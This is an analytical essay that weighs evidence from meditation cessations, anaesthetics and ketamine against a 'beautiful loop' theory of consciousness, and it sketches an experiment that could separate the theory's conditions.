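Some advanced meditators report a "cessation", a gap in which they experienced nothing. Laukkonen, Sacchet and colleagues (2023), in *Cessations of consciousness in meditation*, distinguish two kinds. A brief cessation happens spontaneously in deep meditation and lasts seconds or less. The meditator decides beforehand how long an extended cessation will last, up to about seven days according to Buddhist texts. Both kinds interest researchers because they involve no drug or injury.

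*Neurophenomenological Investigation of Mindfulness Meditation “Cessation” Experiences Using EEG Network Analysis* (van Lutterveld, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of brief cessations. The researchers used 19 scalp electrodes to record electrical activity in one person, Daniel Ingram, a meditation teacher with 26 years of practice and a co-author of the study. He had 69 cessations over 29 sessions and graded each for clarity. The researchers analysed 37 of the 46 that he gave the top grade, leaving out any too close to another cessation or to the start or end of a recording.

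They measured communication with the phase lag index, the measure that Laukkonen cites. Brain waves at two electrodes, A and B, rise and fall at similar rates, and at any moment one of them is slightly ahead. The index depends on how consistently the same one leads:

phase lag index = |moments when A leads − moments when B leads| ÷ all moments

If A leads in 60 moments out of 100 and B in 40, the index is 0.2. It is 0 if each leads half the time and 1 if A always leads. Moments when neither leads add nothing to the numerator by design, because the signal from a single source in the brain can reach both electrodes at the same instant and make two regions look connected when they aren't.

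The index has drawbacks as a measure of a loop. Two regions that communicate in perfect synchrony score zero. A consistent lead may only mean that a third region drives both, with a longer delay to one of them. Above all, a high score doesn't show that signals return to where they started, so one-way signalling could score as high as a loop.

In the alpha band (8 to 13 cycles a second), the average index over all pairs of electrodes fell steadily between about 21 and 3 seconds before a cessation. It rose from 3 seconds after the cessation until the window ended at 40 seconds. A straight line accounted for 59% of the variance over time in the fall and 81% in the rise. The researchers found no such trends around 27 randomly placed control points far from any cessation, and no changes at the other frequencies they tested.

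This looks like what Laukkonen describes, a breakdown in communication accompanied by a loss of consciousness. But each cessation came with an involuntary blink that swamped the recording, so van Lutterveld and colleagues discarded about three seconds on either side. The cessations were short. In one session, Ingram pressed a button directly after each of seven cessations, typically 3.6 seconds after the blink began (van Lutterveld, Cahaly and colleagues, 2026, *Brain criticality and advanced meditation “cessation” events*). The analysis therefore mostly covers the time before he lost consciousness and after he regained it, but testing the theory requires data from the cessations themselves.

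Connectivity was also lowest just after the cessation. In the seconds before the cessation, the index was not significantly lower than in the earliest part of the window, but between 3 and 21 seconds afterwards it was. By then he was awake again and, by his own account, unusually clear. If a low index meant that the loop had stopped, the theory would imply that he was unaware at that time. A separate measure of how integrated the whole network was didn't change.

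Other recordings are inconclusive. An earlier study by Aviva Berkovich-Ohana covered six cessations in two meditators and found *more* long-range synchrony in the faster gamma band, though muscle activity can be mistaken for gamma waves. The 2026 paper found changes in how closely brain activity resembles activity much earlier, but it reanalysed the same 37 cessations, so it isn't independent evidence. Laukkonen and colleagues' 2023 paper compared one meditator's extended cessation with his waking rest and a nap, and found less alpha-band synchrony during the cessation than during either. They warn that such preliminary findings can't support strong conclusions.

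### Longer cessations

Researchers can record for many minutes during an extended cessation, which avoids the problem of the blink. *Neuroelectrophysiological correlates of extended cessation of consciousness in advanced meditators* is a preprint study of five meditators. Their alpha waves weakened, but the complexity of the signal tended to rise. Complexity is roughly how hard a recording is to compress, and it normally falls in sleep and under anaesthesia. Shinozuka and Sacchet (2025) discuss one measure of it in connection with markers of unconsciousness. The preprint concludes that complexity can't be sufficient for consciousness.

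Yang, Kadambi and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous suspension of phenomenal consciousness during extended cessation*, scanned three men with a very powerful MRI machine. Each man tried to remain in cessation during three sessions of about 15 minutes each. For comparison, the men also counted down from 10,000 in fives and silently recalled the past week. The researchers measured how closely activity at each point in the brain rose and fell with activity at the points next to it. During cessation, this local synchrony was higher in visual and other posterior areas, and lower in the insula, the hippocampus and parts of the frontal cortex. Longer-range connectivity fell in areas that combine many kinds of information and rose in sensory and motor areas.

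So communication seems to have shifted rather than collapsed, which fits Laukkonen's description only partly. The result could still fit the theory if the areas needed for the loop were the ones that lost connections. Yang and colleagues call their findings "broadly compatible" with active inference, but also with workspace theory. One of the three men, who entered cessation by a different technique, showed the reverse pattern in some regions. Some of the difference between cessation and the comparison tasks could also come simply from not counting.

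All these studies rely on the meditators' later reports that they had been unaware, but a person who had a faint experience and formed no memory of it would report the same thing. The complexity result strengthens this worry because it could mean either that brain activity can be complex without experience or that the meditators experienced something and forgot it.

If the meditators really were unaware during cessation, a possible explanation is that the brain finally stops expecting to be aware or alert, as Laukkonen and colleagues speculated in 2023. This fits the later beautiful loop theory, where it might mean that field-evidencing stops because the system no longer predicts its own knowing. This explanation is more specific than a loss of connectivity, and testing it would require a way to measure that expectation.

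### What anaesthetics do to feedback

Laukkonen says researchers find the same breakdown with propofol, general anaesthesia and ketamine. Most of the relevant studies examine how the frontal cortex and the parietal cortex, which is further back, influence each other. In these studies, "feedback" means influence from front to back, and "feedforward" means influence from back to front. Feedback is normally stronger than feedforward when people are awake.

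Ku, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Preferential Inhibition of Frontal-to-Parietal Feedback Connectivity Is a Neurophysiologic Correlate*, recorded from 18 surgical patients before, during and after anaesthesia with propofol or the gas sevoflurane. One of their measures, symbolic transfer entropy, is based on how much the past of one signal helps predict another. Suppose that, given its own past, a parietal signal is equally likely to move up or down next, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If adding the frontal signal's past makes predictions correct 80% of the time, the uncertainty drops to 0.72 bits, so 0.28 bits count as feedback. Under both drugs, feedback decreased more than feedforward.

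Ketamine is the more interesting case because it acts on different receptors and leaves a different pattern of brain waves. *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum*, a 2026 review, reports that a dose of 2 milligrams per kilogram nevertheless inhibited feedback signals while preserving feedforward ones. This is better evidence for recursion than the cessation studies provide, because the disruption was specific to feedback, as a loop theory would predict.

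However, the result depends on how connectivity is measured. In *Electroencephalographic effects of ketamine on power, cross-frequency coupling, and connectivity*, alpha-wave connectivity between frontal and parietal regions fell under ketamine according to the phase lag index, but not according to coherence, another standard measure.

Reviewers disagree about how strong the wider evidence is. *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Mechanisms of General Anesthetics Modulate Different Dimensions of Consciousness* calls a functionally disconnected prefrontal cortex "a remarkably consistent finding", whereas *Windows to Consciousness*, a 2025 review, starts from the view that the evidence on frontal-parietal connectivity is unclear. *Level of Consciousness Is Dissociable from Electroencephalographic Measures of Cortical Connectivity* gives another reason for caution, because one group of rats had woken from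 sevoflurane while their fast frontal-parietal connectivity was still significantly below its normal waking level.

### Vivid dreams under ketamine

Ketamine poses a more serious problem. In 2015 Simone Sarasso and colleagues anaesthetised volunteers with propofol, xenon or ketamine until they stopped responding. They then sent a magnetic pulse into each volunteer's cortex and recorded the electrical response. In a waking brain the response spreads to many areas and takes a different form in each, so it is hard to compress. The researchers scored how hard each response was to compress, using the perturbational complexity index.

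Under propofol and xenon, the score was low and the volunteers reported no experience when they woke. Under ketamine, it stayed in the waking range and the volunteers described long, vivid dreams, so they had apparently been conscious although they were unresponsive.

So Laukkonen can't count ketamine as a drug that removes consciousness by breaking the loop. If the patients who lost frontal-to-parietal feedback were also dreaming, awareness can continue without that feedback, and if the feedback measures the loop, ketamine is evidence against the third condition. This isn't certain, because the lost feedback and the dreams were found in different people. Some dreams may also have happened while the drug was wearing off, but that wouldn't explain why the response to the pulse stayed complex while the volunteers were unresponsive.

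The defender's best answer draws on the 2026 review of ketamine, which warns that the feedback tracks *connected* consciousness, meaning awareness of the surroundings. A dreamer has disconnected consciousness, which *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Mechanisms* associates with a network nearer the middle of the brain instead of the frontal and parietal areas at the sides. The loop might keep running in that network under ketamine. That would save the third condition, but ketamine would no longer support it. The defender would also have to stop using the same feedback as evidence for the loop under propofol, unless she had an independent reason to interpret it differently there.

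Propofol's effects still fit the theory, since the drug reduces feedback, lowers the complexity of the brain's response and leaves people with nothing to report, but these effects also fit most other theories.

### Why broken communication can't single out the loop

If propofol cuts communication between distant parts of her brain, the woman with the flash and the sound loses both binding and epistemic depth. Binding fails because the areas that represent the two positions can't combine them. Epistemic depth fails because no finished scene can return to the layers that made it, and no global state can track the precision of every layer. Workspace theory also predicts a loss of consciousness, because a winning inference can't reach every module, as does integrated information theory, because the parts of her brain affect one another less.

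A breakdown of communication in the brain disrupts many processes at once, so it can't show which of them consciousness needs. Suppose, for illustration, that someone assigns a 25% probability to each of four theories, and that the breakdown has a probability of 0.9 under every one. After she observes it, each theory still has a probability of 25%. The evidence could favour all four over a theory on which consciousness has nothing to do with communication, but few researchers hold such a theory.

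If the man under propofol no longer meets any of the beautiful loop theory's three conditions, his case is consistent with the claim that each is necessary, and equally with the claim that only binding is. Anaesthetics also lower general arousal and alter how individual neurons fire, so reduced communication might be a side effect of whatever removes consciousness.

Evidence from ketamine comes slightly closer to separating the conditions. *Ketamine: 50 Years of Modulating the Mind* describes a brain-imaging study in which the drug disrupted volunteers' connections between frontal and posterior cortex but left their visual and auditory networks intact. Processing within each sense may have survived while long-range control weakened. But the study didn't show whether the volunteers could still combine sight with sound, or whether they had lost control of precision. People under ketamine may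 well be dreaming, too.

### An experiment that could separate them

To test epistemic depth on its own, an experimenter would have to change the brain's global control of precision without changing perceptual integration. The following design is an illustration and does not come from the original paper.

Volunteers would do two tasks, each once with the treatment and once with a placebo. The first uses flashes and sounds to measure integration. If integration is intact, a flash at 0 should still pull a sound at 2 to about 0.77. The second tests for a global hyper-model by making two sources of information noisy and checking whether people also trust a third less. In the three-layer example, the middle layer's precision was 0.31 with a hyper-model and 0.55 without one. If that layer receives a reading 6 degrees above a prior whose precision is 0.25, its estimate moves 3.3 degrees with the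 hyper-model and 4.1 degrees without it.

The experimenter wants a treatment that changes the second result from 3.3 to 4.1 and leaves the first at 0.77. If the hyper-model is necessary for awareness, people in the resulting state should be unaware or, since epistemic depth comes in degrees, at least less clearly aware. Reports of ordinary, vivid experience would be strong evidence against this half of the third condition. The minimal theory, which has no global hyper-model, allows for such reports.

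A third task would need to test broadcasting, for example by checking whether a volunteer could use the same sound to speak, point and plan. Without this test, a loss of awareness would support workspace theory as much as the beautiful loop theory. Because an unaware person won't press buttons, the researchers would need to use brain scans to measure at least integration, as Rohe and Noppeney did when they located the areas that combine sights and sounds.

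Finding the treatment is the hard part. Laukkonen suggests researchers might one day alter the loops directly with magnetic pulses or weak currents, but he also says consciousness is spread across the brain, so it is unclear where to aim them. Drugs that act on noradrenaline or acetylcholine reach much of the brain, but they also change arousal.

A simulation would be an easier place to start. Idei and colleagues fixed their networks' connections after training and only then varied W, the weight given to existing beliefs, so they changed global control without altering what the networks had learned. However, W affects the inferences in every module, so varying it in a network that combined sights and sounds would probably change integration too. A human experiment could face the same problem, and researchers might have to adjust the brightness of the flashes and the loudness of the sounds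 until integration matched the placebo sessions.

Reports would still be hard to interpret, because someone who has lost track of her own reliability may stop trusting or mentioning experiences she still has. Asking her after the treatment has worn off would help with her confidence, but her answers would again depend on her memory. The experiment also wouldn't test whether awareness requires the reality model to return to earlier layers. Testing that would require a different intervention that lets the brain form an integrated scene and then blocks its return to those layers.

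### Awareness with almost no content

Some meditators report awareness with almost nothing in it, unlike cessation, in which awareness is supposed to be absent. If these reports are accurate, a reality model and Bayesian binding may not be necessary for awareness, because there seems to be no world, body or self to model and nothing to bind.

The stages that traditionally lead up to an extended cessation remove content step by step. In the 2023 paper, Laukkonen and colleagues list four late stages in which sensory experience is largely or totally gone: infinite space, infinite consciousness, nothingness, and neither perception nor non-perception. They think even the last two involve some subtle experience.

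Coming out of cessation may provide a sharper case. The three men whom Yang and colleagues scanned reported that, when they emerged, they felt vivid clarity, awareness without an object, and no separation from their surroundings. Two of them said that thought came back first, then bodily sensation, then inner speech. If these reports are literally accurate, the men were aware before their reality model contained a body. However, the questionnaire asked how they *typically* experience cessation, and two of the men answered it only after data collection had ended. The answers may partly reflect what the men had learned to expect.

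The theory's supporters can argue that the reality model had shrunk without disappearing. Metzinger has proposed that bare awareness is the brain's representation of its own alertness, and Laukkonen and colleagues take up that suggestion. The model would then contain only that representation, which would be trivially coherent because there was nothing else for it to fit with. A great deal of modelling and binding may also have continued without leaving any trace in memory.

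The first reply is plausible, but it weakens the first condition. The abstract requires a model of a world, and a single signal meaning "alert" hardly qualifies as one. If it does count, the condition no longer explains why ordinary awareness includes a scene and a body. The second reply keeps the original condition but makes the reports almost useless as evidence, even for people who use them to argue that awareness doesn't need a self. The reports give some reason to doubt that the first two conditions are necessary in their full form, but not enough to reject them.

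### Borrowing tests from rival theories

Laukkonen hopes to borrow experimental tools from integrated information theory and workspace theory. Until recently, supporters of the two theories seldom used those tools on each other's theories. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025), in *Consciousness science*, cite a review which found that only 35% of experiments on theories of consciousness were designed from the start to test a theory's predictions, only 7% tested more than one theory, and only 15% ended up challenging a theory. They also cite a survey that found over 200 approaches to consciousness, and such experiments are not a promising way to narrow these down.

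In an adversarial collaboration, supporters of rival theories agree on an experiment and commit to conflicting predictions, and neutral researchers collect the data. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published the first large test of workspace theory against integrated information theory. The consortium showed 256 people faces, objects and letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds and recorded their brain activity with three methods.

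Workspace theory predicted that frontal cortex would represent what people saw, with a burst of activity when the picture appeared and another when it vanished. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as the picture lasted. The results partly supported both theories. The researchers could read the category of a picture from frontal activity, and activity at the back of the brain did last as long as the picture. But frontal cortex carried little information about some other features, the burst at the end was mostly missing, and the researchers did not find the sustained synchrony at the back of the brain.

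The experiment also found synchrony between frontal and early visual areas that depended on what people were seeing. Workspace theory had predicted such a link, so the finding isn't distinctive support for the loop theory, though it could be a sign of the reality model returning to an early layer. To test their theory with the same tools, Laukkonen and his co-authors would have to say where the returning model should appear, how soon, and for how long, and accept that they might be wrong. Laukkonen says that they concentrated at first on the computations and have only begun to work out how a brain might carry them out.

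Another collaboration, INTREPID, is testing active inference against integrated information theory and a second theory based on prediction, but no results seem to have appeared yet. The theories differ, for example, on whether disabling neurons that are silent but could have fired can change an experience. Integrated information theory implies that it can, because disabling them changes what the system could do. Active inference gives no obvious reason to expect this if the beliefs and signals stay the same. Even if the results clearly favoured active inference, they would not support the loop in particular, because the minimal theory also uses active inference but has no loop.
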